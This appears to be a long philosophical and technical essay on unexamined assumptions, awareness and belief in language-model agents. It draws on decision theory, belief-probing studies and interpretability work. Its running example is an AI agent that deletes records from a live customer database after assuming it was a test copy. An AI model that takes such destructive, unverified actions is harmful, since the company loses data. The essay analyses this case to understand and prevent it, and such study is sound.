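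Agents should still make assumptions, because considering every possibility would take too long. Someone planning how to reach a banana does not need to consider that it might fly away, and could do little about it if it did. Assumptions narrow the possibilities to those that are likely enough to matter and that the agent can do something about. De Jager concludes that assumptions need to be true most of the time and easy to give up when they are not.

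He also thinks that most of these assumptions would survive scrutiny. A finite mind has an endless supply of them, such as that Big Ben is larger than the logician Frege's left earlobe, and almost all would be confirmed at once if anyone brought them up. People mostly notice the ones that fail. Likewise, investigators who study only accidents miss the many times an agent correctly assumed that a test copy was a test copy.

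### The database decision with numbers

A calculation shows how an assumption can change what an agent does. Suppose that deleting the old entries is worth 10 to the company if the database is a test copy and costs it 1,000 if the database is live, while leaving them alone is worth 0. The agent can first check which it is, at a cost of 1. The check is always right, and the agent then deletes the entries only if the database is a copy.

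Let *p* be the probability the agent gives to the database being live. Its two main options then have these expected values:

- deleting at once: 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*
- checking first: 10(1 − *p*) − 1.

| The agent's view of the live database | Deleting at once | Checking first | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never considers it | 10 | 9 | Deletes |
| Considers it and gives it 0.05% | 9.495 | 8.995 | Deletes |
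| Considers it and gives it 5% | −40.5 | 8.5 | Checks |

An agent that never considers that the database might be live has no reason to check, since checking would lower the expected value by 1 and tell it nothing it doesn't already take for granted. If someone raises the possibility and the agent assigns it a 5% probability, deleting at once becomes by far the worst option. The two options have equal expected value when *p*, the agent's probability that the database is live, is 0.1%, and checking is better whenever *p* is higher.

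The agent that puts the chance of the database being live at 0.05% also deletes without checking, and it does just as much damage if the database is live. But its decision was reasonable if its estimate was right. Out of 10,000 such databases, five would be live, and deleting from them would cost 5,000, whereas checking all 10,000 would cost 10,000.

The two agents that delete should respond differently to a mere mention of live data. The one that had already settled on a 0.05% chance of live data learns nothing from the mention and deletes anyway. The one that had never considered the possibility has to decide how likely it is, and may then check. Experiments can use this difference to look for assumptions, but it does not always appear, because the second agent might also arrive at 0.05%. De Jager makes a similar point about people. Someone asked whether they locked their bicycle may go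 and look, but hardly anyone asked whether a fire has just started in a far corner of the building gets up to check, even though they can't be certain that it hasn't.

### Unawareness and zero probability

An agent that gives live data a probability of exactly zero also values deleting at 10 and checking at 9, so it is unclear whether unawareness differs from assigning a probability of zero. *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2009) quotes a referee who called it folk wisdom that the two are often the same, but did not know whether this was right.

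Schipper argued that choices can tell them apart. In his example, the buyer of a firm can choose between three contracts that differ only in their terms for a possible lawsuit. Under contract 1, the buyer bears the cost of the lawsuit, and under contract 2, the seller does. Under contract 3, the seller also bears the cost, but the buyer pays the seller extra if there is no lawsuit. The table shows what each contract is worth to the buyer.

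| Contract | If there is a lawsuit | If there is no lawsuit | To a buyer who never thinks of lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 80 | 100 |

A buyer who gives the lawsuit zero probability is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2. But she is certain there will be no lawsuit, so she prefers contract 2 to contract 3, which would cost her 20. A buyer who is unaware of lawsuits is indifferent between all three. No assignment of probabilities explains this indifference, since a lawsuit and its absence cannot both have probability zero.

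Economists call an event null for someone if changing what happens in that event never affects their choices. Schipper proved that, in his model, a person is unaware of an event exactly when the event and its negation are both null. His companion paper, *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2011), reached the same result by a different route. In that paper, a person considers a state possible if they ever prefer one option to another that differs from it only in that state.

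These results do not carry over directly to assumptions. Schipper uses lattice models and describes unawareness as a lack of conception, while de Jager is mainly interested in people who have the relevant concepts but fail to apply them, such as Walt, who knows what a car is. This difference also affects the test. As with the database agent's choice between two commands, a buyer who simply assumes that there will be no lawsuit might make the same choice as one who has considered the possibility and ruled it out.

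Schipper also recognised the practical problem that reading the fine print may make the buyer aware of lawsuits. She might then choose contract A over B, then B over C, and then C over A. Such a cycle could mean that C made her think of something new. An observer would not know what it was, but she should now choose B if offered A and B again. The cycle could therefore reveal that she had been unaware of something, even though the experiment removed her unawareness.

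### What happens when awareness grows

A zero probability also behaves differently from an assumption when new evidence appears. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given evidence, multiplies the old probability of a hypothesis by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. An agent that followed this rule and assigned zero probability to the database being live could not change its mind even after reading a notice that it was live.

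Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, developed a theory in which the range of possibilities can expand. They build the possible states from the actions available to an agent and the consequences it can think of, so that each state assigns a consequence to every action. With two actions and two consequences, there are four conceivable states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine. In their example, Columbus could allow for sinking, turning back or reaching India when he planned his voyage, but not for finding a new continent.

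When new possibilities appear in this theory, the old ones lose probability in proportion to what they had. Suppose the database agent thinks there is an 80% chance that nobody uses the copy and a 20% chance that somebody still does. If it then gives 5% to the database being live, the old possibilities fall to 76% and 19%, and the first remains four times as likely as the second. The theory gives no basis for assigning the new possibility 5% rather than 0.05%, although the decision to check depends on that number. The proportional rule is also questionable, because an agent that realises the folder may not be what it seems could reasonably conclude that somebody is more likely to be using the copy than it had thought.

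Karni and Vierø separately treat cases in which the actions and consequences are already familiar. French doctors in Panama put the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but did not connect the two. The database agent may be in a similar position if it knows how to delete records and that a shop can lose its data, but never links these facts. Karni and Vierø say that such a connection has zero probability until new evidence establishes it. That fits the doctors, but Walt began to take the car seriously after a question that gave him no evidence.

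Agents can also prepare for possibilities they have not thought of. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their approach to people who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine and who give some weight to how good or bad these might be.

### Whether assumptions are only very confident beliefs

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that an assumption is just a belief held with great confidence. Schipper shows that an outside modeller can reproduce an unaware agent's choices by assigning zero probability to everything the agent doesn't think about. He argues that these can't be the agent's own probabilities, because nobody can say "I give this zero probability because I am unaware of it" without thinking about it. This is a good argument, but it doesn't by itself help someone who can observe only the agent's behaviour to tell whether the agent is unaware of a possibility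 or gives it zero probability.

The way agents respond to a bare mention is better evidence against the sceptic. An agent that deletes when nobody mentions the possibility of live data, but checks when somebody does, is not acting as if it had given that possibility a probability of zero or 0.05%. No evidence could have changed its mind if the probability were zero, and a question that carried no information should not have changed a probability of 0.05%.

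The sceptic can reply that questions usually carry information, since people rarely ask whether a database is live for no reason. To move from 0.05% to 5% by Bayes' rule, the agent would have to think the question about 105 times as likely to come up when the database is live as when it is a copy. A ratio that high might be reasonable if the question came from the person who runs the company's servers. It is much less plausible if the agent knew that the possibility came from a list somebody had put together at random. The argument against the sceptic therefore depends on how good the evidence is that the mention carried no information.

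Another reply is that the agent already had a probability of 5% stored and failed to use it. This is close to the version of de Jager's account in which an agent's information already covers worlds it does not have in mind, so the two sides may disagree mainly about the word "belief". In Belardinelli and Schipper's dinner conversation, the economist doubts whether knowledge stays the same when awareness grows, and this reply raises that doubt again. The computer scientist suggests comparing two states of mind that differ only in awareness, to isolate its effect. The economist answers that Fagin and Halpern's models do not always contain such a pair. De Jager's examples suggest that such a pair may also be hard to find in practice, because thinking about a possibility often changes what people believe about it.

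The sceptic's case is strongest for assumptions that survive scrutiny. Suppose an agent has not considered that the records it is about to delete might be live data, but would give that possibility only 0.05% if it did. It would delete the records whether or not anyone mentioned the possibility, as would an agent that had already considered it and was confident the data were not live. Telling the two agents apart would require evidence of what happened inside them before they acted.

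## Whether language models have beliefs at all

Evidence of what happened inside an agent before it acted can reveal a belief only if the agent has beliefs. Some researchers doubt that language models have any. Others would accept that they do if the network contains something that functions as a belief, or if treating the system as a believer predicts its behavior. People investigating the deleted customer records could therefore agree on the contents of the logs and still disagree about whether the agent believed anything.

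### Scepticism about the bare model

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan argues that someone who asks a language model a question is really asking how a piece of text is likely to continue, given the statistics of human language. He argues that further training on people's ratings of the answers does not change this. He concludes that a bare model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". A 2023 paper by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer discusses the wider debate over whether language models understand anything.

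On this view the database agent had no purely implicit belief, because it had no beliefs at all. An investigator could still say that the test files in the folder made a delete command a more likely continuation, and could check this by removing the files and running the agent again.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that the sceptics confuse what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans keep track of the truth, at least about some things, because doing so helped. A network trained to predict text might likewise keep track of which statements are true because this improves its predictions. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as a hypothesis to test, and they would stop describing language models as having beliefs if no network turned out to contain anything that qualifies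 as a belief.

A language model's fluent talk about belief does not establish whether it has beliefs. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Assertion and Belief* that models mostly recognise that it is odd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", but seem to do so by recalling a rule about such sentences.

Shanahan also distinguishes the bare model from the system around it, since people use the same name for both. His argument about sequence prediction therefore doesn't settle whether an agent with a harness and tools could have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that systems like language agents can have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of philosophical accounts. One reason is that designers intend the sentences these agents store to play the role that beliefs and desires play in everyday explanations of behaviour. This reason applies to what an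 agent writes down, such as "the selected entries are more than seven years old". It doesn't support attributing to the agent a belief that the customer database was a test copy, since the agent never wrote that down.

### Belief as a representation that the model uses

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the network partly because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes work badly on a language model. An experimenter can learn which of two events a person thinks is more likely by asking them to pick one and paying them a dollar if it happens. A model cannot collect the dollar and might not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein also argued in 2024 that language models do not plan far ahead and affect the world only by producing text. That argument is weaker for an agent that runs commands on a company's servers, because observers have much more behaviour to study.

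"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" proposes four criteria for a representation inside a model to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: what researchers read from the representation is mostly correct on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: the representation respects logic and does not change when someone rephrases a sentence. It also covers combinations of sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
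- *Uniformity*: researchers can read the representation in the same way across subjects, for example in sentences about cities and in sentences about numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it works out what to write.

Accuracy is the natural first test of whether language models have beliefs, because true beliefs would help explain why the models perform so well. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that others had trained to tell true statements from false ones. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

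Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer should be confident that it is either even or odd. Coherence alone is not enough to show belief, since a consistent record of what most Westerners believe could pass the same test. Perfect coherence would require something close to logical omniscience, and Herrmann and Levinstein do not expect it of models any more than of people.

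Use means that a representation affects what the model does. In a simplified example, a model has to say whether someone going out in the rain should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers find the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and shift them towards those typical of false statements. If the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation. The test is harder to apply to beliefs than to grammar. A model whose representation of "people" has been switched from plural to singular should continue with "is" instead of "are". The effect of changing a belief is less predictable because it depends on what else the model is doing. For example, true beliefs would help a model that was trying to deceive someone as much as one that was trying to inform them.

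Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria. They trained probes to find a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. They did this for the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer, and for single attention heads, which move information between tokens.

| Criterion | What Mendozza and Søgaard found |
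|---|---|
| Accuracy | Large models distinguish strongly between true and false statements |
| Use | Shifting activations along the probe's direction reliably changes what the model goes on to do |
| Coherence | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on varied data find a direction that is consistent across subjects |

The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism (functionalists define a mental state by its role in a larger system). For comparison, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Bürger and colleagues used one middle layer of the small model Llama-3-8B to predict whether statements were true, with 94% accuracy.

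The finding on use is the most important of the four for explaining actions, because accurate information could be present in the network without having any effect. Moderate coherence is harder to interpret. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends treating a probe's output as an estimate of how strongly the model's representations support a statement, not as a direct reading of the model's degree of belief. If that is right, some of the incoherence could come from the probe rather than the model.

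On this account, a purely implicit belief would be a representation that marks "this is a test copy" as true and contributes to the delete command, even though the agent is not considering the question. Researchers have not looked for quite this so far. They normally feed the model a sentence and read the activations it produces, which Herrmann and Levinstein compare to scanning the brain of someone who is contemplating a claim. Feeding the database agent the sentence "this is a test copy" would raise the possibility it had not considered. The probes in *Reasoning Theater* (2026) can read a model's final answer from its activations while it is still reasoning, so a model may represent something it has not yet written. But the model in that experiment was already working on the question it had been asked.

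There may also be no internal representation to find. Walt did not need a mental note that the keys were not in the car to search everywhere else. If the agent wrote the delete command because nothing in the network represented a live database, no representation of a test copy contributed to the command. Fagin and Halpern's logic could still describe the agent as implicitly believing that the database was a copy, but Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria would give no reason to attribute that belief to it.

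### Belief as what predicts rational action

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for reading beliefs from a network's internals are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behaviour. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in a 2025 paper quoted by Smolin and Wilder, define belief in terms of behaviour: a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when its actions are predictable enough assuming that it is rational and has them. Philosophers call this view interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that belief in this sense does not require consciousness and that very simple creatures could have it.

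Being predictable isn't enough for a system to have beliefs. A clock is predictable, but we gain nothing by saying that it believes it is noon. Wilder explains in a blog post that we have to make the prediction by attributing a rational agent's beliefs to the system, which requires some standard of what such an agent ought to believe. Otherwise an observer could explain any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs.

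A language model need not be perfectly consistent to have beliefs. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a dramatised exchange, an audience member objects to the word "beliefs" because models are only patterns of activation. The speaker answers that people's beliefs are not clearly consistent either, and that the beliefs researchers find in people depend on the method they use.

An interpretationist would judge the database agent by how it acts across many databases. A single deletion could mean that the agent wants to protect live data but took this database for a copy, or that it doesn't care about live data. If it deletes freely whenever the surroundings suggest a copy and takes care whenever they suggest live data, the first explanation would predict its actions better.

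The interpretationist would also need evidence that the agent had not considered the alternative to call the belief purely implicit. The definition mentions only beliefs, desires and rationality, and a rational agent that is certain of something does not start to doubt it just because someone mentions the alternative. If the agent stops to check as soon as someone mentions live databases, an interpreter could predict this by adding awareness to the description. Otherwise, the interpreter would have to say that the agent never had the belief or was not fully rational.

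### Sixteen answers and one number

Smolin and Wilder tested whether attributing beliefs to language models predicts what they do. They gave nine models the same cases in many forms and asked whether a single number per case could account for all of a model's responses to it. This number, *z*, lies between 0 and 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief in some event. It is a latent variable, so they can't observe it directly and have to infer it statistically from the responses.

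The cases came from three domains, with 500 in each:

- *Kidney disease*: the model reads a real patient's profile from an American health survey and has to decide whether to recommend screening for chronic kidney disease.
- *Werewolf*: the model reads part of a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and has to decide whether to vote against a particular player.
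- *Social science*: the model reads the materials of a survey experiment and has to predict which of two groups will have the higher average result.

Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs from each model for every case. In three of them, the model reported how likely the event was, first as a numerical probability, then as a choice between five ranges, and then as a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 presented four decisions in three ways each. For example, one version might tell the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 5%. Another might tell it to treat a missed case as 19 times as costly as an unnecessary test, and a third might offer a bet that wins 19 points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise. Someone who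 maximises expected value would say yes to all three whenever the probability is above 5%.

Their statistical model ties each yes-or-no decision to the degree of belief:

logit Pr(yes) = *α* + *β* · logit(*z*)

Here logit(*z*) is the logarithm of *z*/(1 − *z*), and each kind of decision has its own *α* and *β*. *β* must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Together, *α* and *β* determine the threshold, which is the degree of belief at which the model answers yes half the time. *β* also determines how sharply its answers change around that threshold. If *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, the threshold is about 12%. A model that gives a patient a 5% chance of disease would then recommend screening 28% of the time, and one that gives a 30% chance would recommend it 76% of the time. If *α* is 8 and *β* is 4, the threshold stays the same, but those rates of recommendation become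 2% and 99%. For the numerical probability, Smolin and Wilder assume that the reports scatter around *z* itself, which fixes the scale of *z*.

They fitted the equations for each model and domain on some of the cases and made predictions about others. They inferred *z* from the three reports to predict the 13 decisions, and from the decisions to predict the reports. They measured success with the concordance index and *R*². The concordance index is the proportion of comparisons between cases that the prediction puts in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. *R*² is the share of the variation in the outputs that the predictions account for.

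For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and *R*² between 60% and 90%. Less capable models scored much lower. The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which they could extract all 16 answers. For most models they kept nearly all cases, but for Llama 3.1 70B they kept 63% of the Werewolf cases.

Two further results make it harder to dismiss the number as a statistical convenience. Smolin and Wilder found that giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions, and neither did allowing more flexible curves. They also fitted the equations with one way of presenting the decision, or one whole domain, left out, and then predicted the responses to it. For the most capable models, these predictions were still good, with *R*² between roughly 0.6 and 0.8.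 They would not have been if the models had only separate habits for each kind of question.

In the strongest models, the stated numerical probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of all the responses together, measured as concordance above the 0.5 expected from guessing. For instance, if all the responses together gave a concordance of 0.90, a stated probability that gave 0.87 would recover about 92%. Weaker models' stated probabilities were much poorer summaries of their responses. Their decisions also depended on the wording, and they often needed a stronger belief to say yes when the decision was framed as a bet. These effects were largely absent in the strongest model.

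Smolin and Wilder also ran a check based on work by Yamin and colleagues. If *z* captures all of a model's information about whether a patient is ill, then once *z* is known, the model's screening decision should not help predict the patient's health any further. For highly capable models, the average relative deviation from this ideal was below 5%.

Larger models don't always have more consistent beliefs, despite the link between consistency and capability. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) used multiple-choice questions in which every option was correct, and found that size alone did not improve consistency. Further training on code and mathematical text improved it but also led to more logical failures. These findings are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's, because they ranked their models by a general capability index, and a model can become more capable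 without becoming larger.

### What the prompts had already mentioned

Smolin and Wilder provide good evidence that belief is a useful description of capable models in single decisions of this kind. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. A more serious limitation for studying assumptions is that every prompt in their experiment names the unknown. The screening prompts mention chronic kidney disease, the Werewolf prompts ask about a particular player, and the social science prompts say which two conditions to compare.

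Each prompt presents the proposition to the model before it answers, so any belief that *z* measures is explicit. The experiment cannot show what the model would have assumed if the prompt had not mentioned the proposition.

For kidney disease, that would require a task in which the condition matters but the prompt doesn't mention it. Some common painkillers can harm people with kidney disease, so the model might be asked to recommend a painkiller for the same patient. A model whose 16 answers in the original experiment were perfectly coherent could still put the chance of kidney disease at 20% when asked, then recommend one of those painkillers as if the chance were zero because the prompt didn't mention kidneys.

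The result about stated probabilities has the same limit. The answer to a single question recovers over 90% of the predictive performance for decisions whose prompts also name the event. It is unknown whether that answer would predict the painkiller recommendation.

### The network, the conversation and the persona

Suppose a developer opens a new conversation with the same model the day after the deletion, shows it the folder and asks whether the customer database is a test copy. The same weights produce the answer, but in a different context. Whether the answer is evidence about the belief behind the deletion depends on what held that belief, for example the weights themselves or the model in the earlier context.

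Smolin and Wilder distinguish a model, which is a particular set of weights, from an instance, which is a model together with the text in its context. To compare them, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain. For every case they sampled five separate pieces of reasoning from the same prompt, then asked for a numerical probability five separate times after each piece, which produced 750 answers per model and domain. The piece of reasoning an answer followed typically accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a case. If belief belonged to the weights alone, answers that shared a piece of reasoning would be no more alike than answers that did not.

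They then sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked for all 16 outputs after each one. Responses that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict responses that followed another, so instances of a model have a lot in common. But predictions were generally better, sometimes substantially, when the evidence came from the same instance. These experiments used only two of the nine models, and neither was the most capable, so the proportion could differ in stronger systems.

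An assumption about one company's customer database probably belongs to an instance, because nothing in the weights concerns that database and the agent encountered it only through the folder listing in its context. A sentence in the context could be enough to correct it. The network could hold a general expectation that databases stored among test files are copies. That expectation would affect every conversation that involved such a folder, and a developer might have to train the network further to change it.

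Awareness is even more likely to be specific to a single conversation. If a user mentions live databases in one conversation, the possibility comes up only there. When a developer questions a new instance, it may share the old one's expectations, but the question has led it to consider a possibility the old one may have missed.

A third candidate is the persona, the character that a model adopts because of its training or instructions. Wilder asks how to interpret a model that acts very differently under different personas. It might be a platform that simulates several agents, each with its own beliefs, or a single agent with its own beliefs beneath them all. Suppose a model treats old databases as clutter when instructed to act as an office assistant, but always asks about backups first when instructed to act as a database administrator. The assumption that old databases are clutter would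 recur across conversations with the assistant and never appear in those with the administrator, so it would make sense to attribute it to the assistant persona. An evaluator who tested only the administrator would not detect it.

Agents complicate this because the harness can drop information from the context mid-task. Suppose the agent had read that the customer database was live, but deleted the entries after that note had dropped out of its context. Someone who regards the whole agent as the believer could say that it learned the database was live and then forgot. But if the believer is the model together with its current context, the instance that wrote the delete command never had that information.

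## What awareness could be in a language model

To describe the database agent in the logic of general awareness, we have to decide which sentences belong in its awareness set. No part of a neural network is labeled as that set, and at least four things could serve as it. Whether the agent counts as having been aware that the customer database might be live depends on which one we choose.

| What awareness could consist in | Was the agent aware that the database might be live? |
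|---|---|
| The model has the concept of a live database | Yes |
| The model would bring up live databases if someone asked a suitable question | Probably |
| During the task, the model's activations represent the matter in a form it could put into words | Unknown until someone measures them |
| The model wrote about the matter during the task | No |

### Having the concept

If having the concept were enough for awareness, almost all of a modern model's assumptions would be explicit beliefs, because models trained on a large share of human writing rarely lack everyday concepts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, including little-known ones, and found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95% to 98% of them. Models that have stored that much surely have the concept of a live database.

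A model may lack information that emerged after its training or exists only inside one company. For instance, a company might mark its live databases with a blue tag that no public text explains. An agent that sees the tag would not know what it means, but it could still consider whether the database is live. The lattice models of Heifetz and colleagues therefore describe this agent badly, because an unaware agent in those models cannot express the possibility. The database agent's failure is more like Walt's when he did not think of the car.

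### What a model brings up when asked

If someone asked the agent, before it ran the command, whether anything might go wrong, it might well answer that the database could be live. This would show that the agent could think of the possibility when asked, just as Walt could have listed the car if Pat had asked where people leave their keys. It would not show that the agent had considered the possibility while working. The answer also depends on the question, and experiments on factual knowledge show how much.

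In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts stated in one order, then asked about them in the other. Some sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. There were 30 facts of each kind, each in 30 paraphrases. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly.

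| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When given the description from a fact that put the name first, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set.

A milder version of the effect appears with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which orders GPT-4 saw in training, and its training may have discouraged it from giving out personal information. But Llama-1 models without such training showed the same gap.

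The failure disappears when the fact is in the context. If GPT-4 reads "A is B" in its prompt, it can easily infer "B is A". The database agent learned about the customer database from its context, so the reversal curse probably doesn't explain its mistake. The curse could matter if the company had trained the model on documentation that says "the live customer database is in the folder qa_archive". An agent that comes across qa_archive would then have to recall the fact in the opposite order, and might not connect the folder with live data.

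*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the reversal curse to word order in the training data. In its controlled experiments, models trained on facts in both orders answered forward and reverse questions almost equally well. It concludes that the curse does not come from failing to understand inverse relations, such as parent and child.

Newer models still have the problem in a different form. Calderon and colleagues distinguished facts a model has stored from facts it can recall. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in its original setting, for example by completing the Wikipedia passage it came from. They counted it as recalled only if the model could answer four questions about it, two forward and two reversed, with more than half of the gradable answers to each question correct. This standard is strict, since a fact doesn't count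 as recalled if the model fails even one reversed question. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts when they answered without reasoning first. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

Reverse questions were harder than direct ones when models had to produce the answer, but no harder when they had to pick it from four options. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer but doesn't identify it. For some facts, seeing the answer seems to be enough for the model to use what it had already stored, much as Pat's question about the interview reminded Walt of something he knew.

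The logic can represent a model that has stored a fact but recalls it in only one direction. "A is B" and "B is A" are true in the same situations, so an agent that implicitly believes one implicitly believes the other, but its awareness set may contain only one of them. The common restriction that makes awareness depend only on vocabulary would rule this out, because both sentences use the same words. There is little reason to say that the GPT-3 model held the reversed belief even implicitly, because when a question gave it the description, the correct name was no more likely than any other.

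### Representations that a model could put into words

A measurement inside the network could show whether the agent was considering live data before anyone asked. The most relevant work so far comes from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activations that it is in a position to talk about, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model says, now or later in the text. For each layer they computed

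*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, *t′*) / ∂*h*(this layer, *t*)

Here *h* is the activations, *t* is a position in the text, and *t′* is the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a layer's activations by *J* estimates their usual contribution to the final layer. The model's normal output step then converts this estimate into a score for every token. Ranking the tokens by score gives a list of words that the activations dispose the model to say.

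Averaging over many prompts matters because activations can lead to a word in one text without representing that word in general. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that combines a few of these word directions, usually at most 25. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, so most of what the network computes lies outside it.

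Two-hop questions show what the J-space does. These questions require an intermediate fact that appears in neither the question nor the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the model never wrote the word. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

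Across 50 such prompts, swapping the intermediate changed the answer to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 normally answered nearly all of these prompts correctly, but its accuracy fell almost to zero when the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions across a wide range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. On mathematical word problems, this removal reduced accuracy much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

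Capable models can draw some conclusions without writing anything down. Opus 4.5 solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in one pass, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. But a model that can combine two facts to answer a question may still fail to combine them in the middle of a long task when nothing in its instructions requires the conclusion.

Other information guides the model without entering the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 short passages with lines of roughly equal width. When asked to continue a passage, the model broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When asked for the length of a line instead, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens while it was reading. After the same replacement, it answered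 65. The pattern held across eleven passages.

In a similar experiment on grammar, the model correctly predicted an adjective without "adjective" appearing in the lens, but the word appeared when the researchers asked what part of speech would come next. In related tests, merely mentioning a concept could bring it into the J-space almost as strongly as telling the model to concentrate on it.

This comes close to the awareness that de Jager's account needs. The line length guides what the model writes, but the model doesn't consider it in a form it could report until someone asks about it. If information about test copies in the database agent's activations led it to write the delete command, while no related words appeared in the lens, we would have good reason to call its belief purely implicit. So far the evidence is about properties of text, such as line length and part of speech. Gurnee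 and colleagues did not test whether an agent's unexamined belief about the world can guide a consequential action in the same way.

The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, and it does not show how the words fit together. If "live" and "database" appeared while the agent was writing its command, the agent might have been thinking about this database or a different one. An investigator also could not tell from the words whether the agent thought the database was live. Being aware of a proposition involves no opinion on its truth, so this is not a problem for detecting awareness, but the investigator would need other evidence to establish the belief.

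*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects several responses that Anthropic invited and published. For one of them, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He accepts that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, but he is less convinced by the detailed claims about its properties. He also expects the lens to miss important things and to raise false alarms, so an empty readout is only weak evidence that the agent had not considered live data.

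### What the model has written down

Requiring the agent to have written about live databases is too strict a test of awareness, although anyone with the transcript can check it. The same test would count a model as unaware of spiders even when it used the concept "spider", without writing the word, to work out the number of legs.

A model can also settle on an answer before writing it. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen3-4B write several lines about a simple arithmetic question before giving its verdict. At each token, they computed how likely the model was to continue with "yes" or with "no". On average, its preference stabilized 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, including when the verdict was wrong. They caution that this measures a preference between specified answers, not belief in general.

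Writing can also be too generous a test of awareness if it includes text that the model only read. The note "customer database live since March" may be in the agent's context without affecting anything it does. In this case, the best working definition of awareness is that during the task the model represents, in a form it could report, the possibility that the database is live. The agent's own written reasoning about live data would normally be good evidence of awareness, but the absence of such reasoning would not show that the agent was unaware.

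### Describing its own states and habits

If a model could reliably report what it is taking for granted, developers would not need to look inside it. In one encouraging experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, then added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to its activations while it read the message. The model named the word in most trials. Disabling the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that relay J-space contents between positions reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%. Disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not reduce it.

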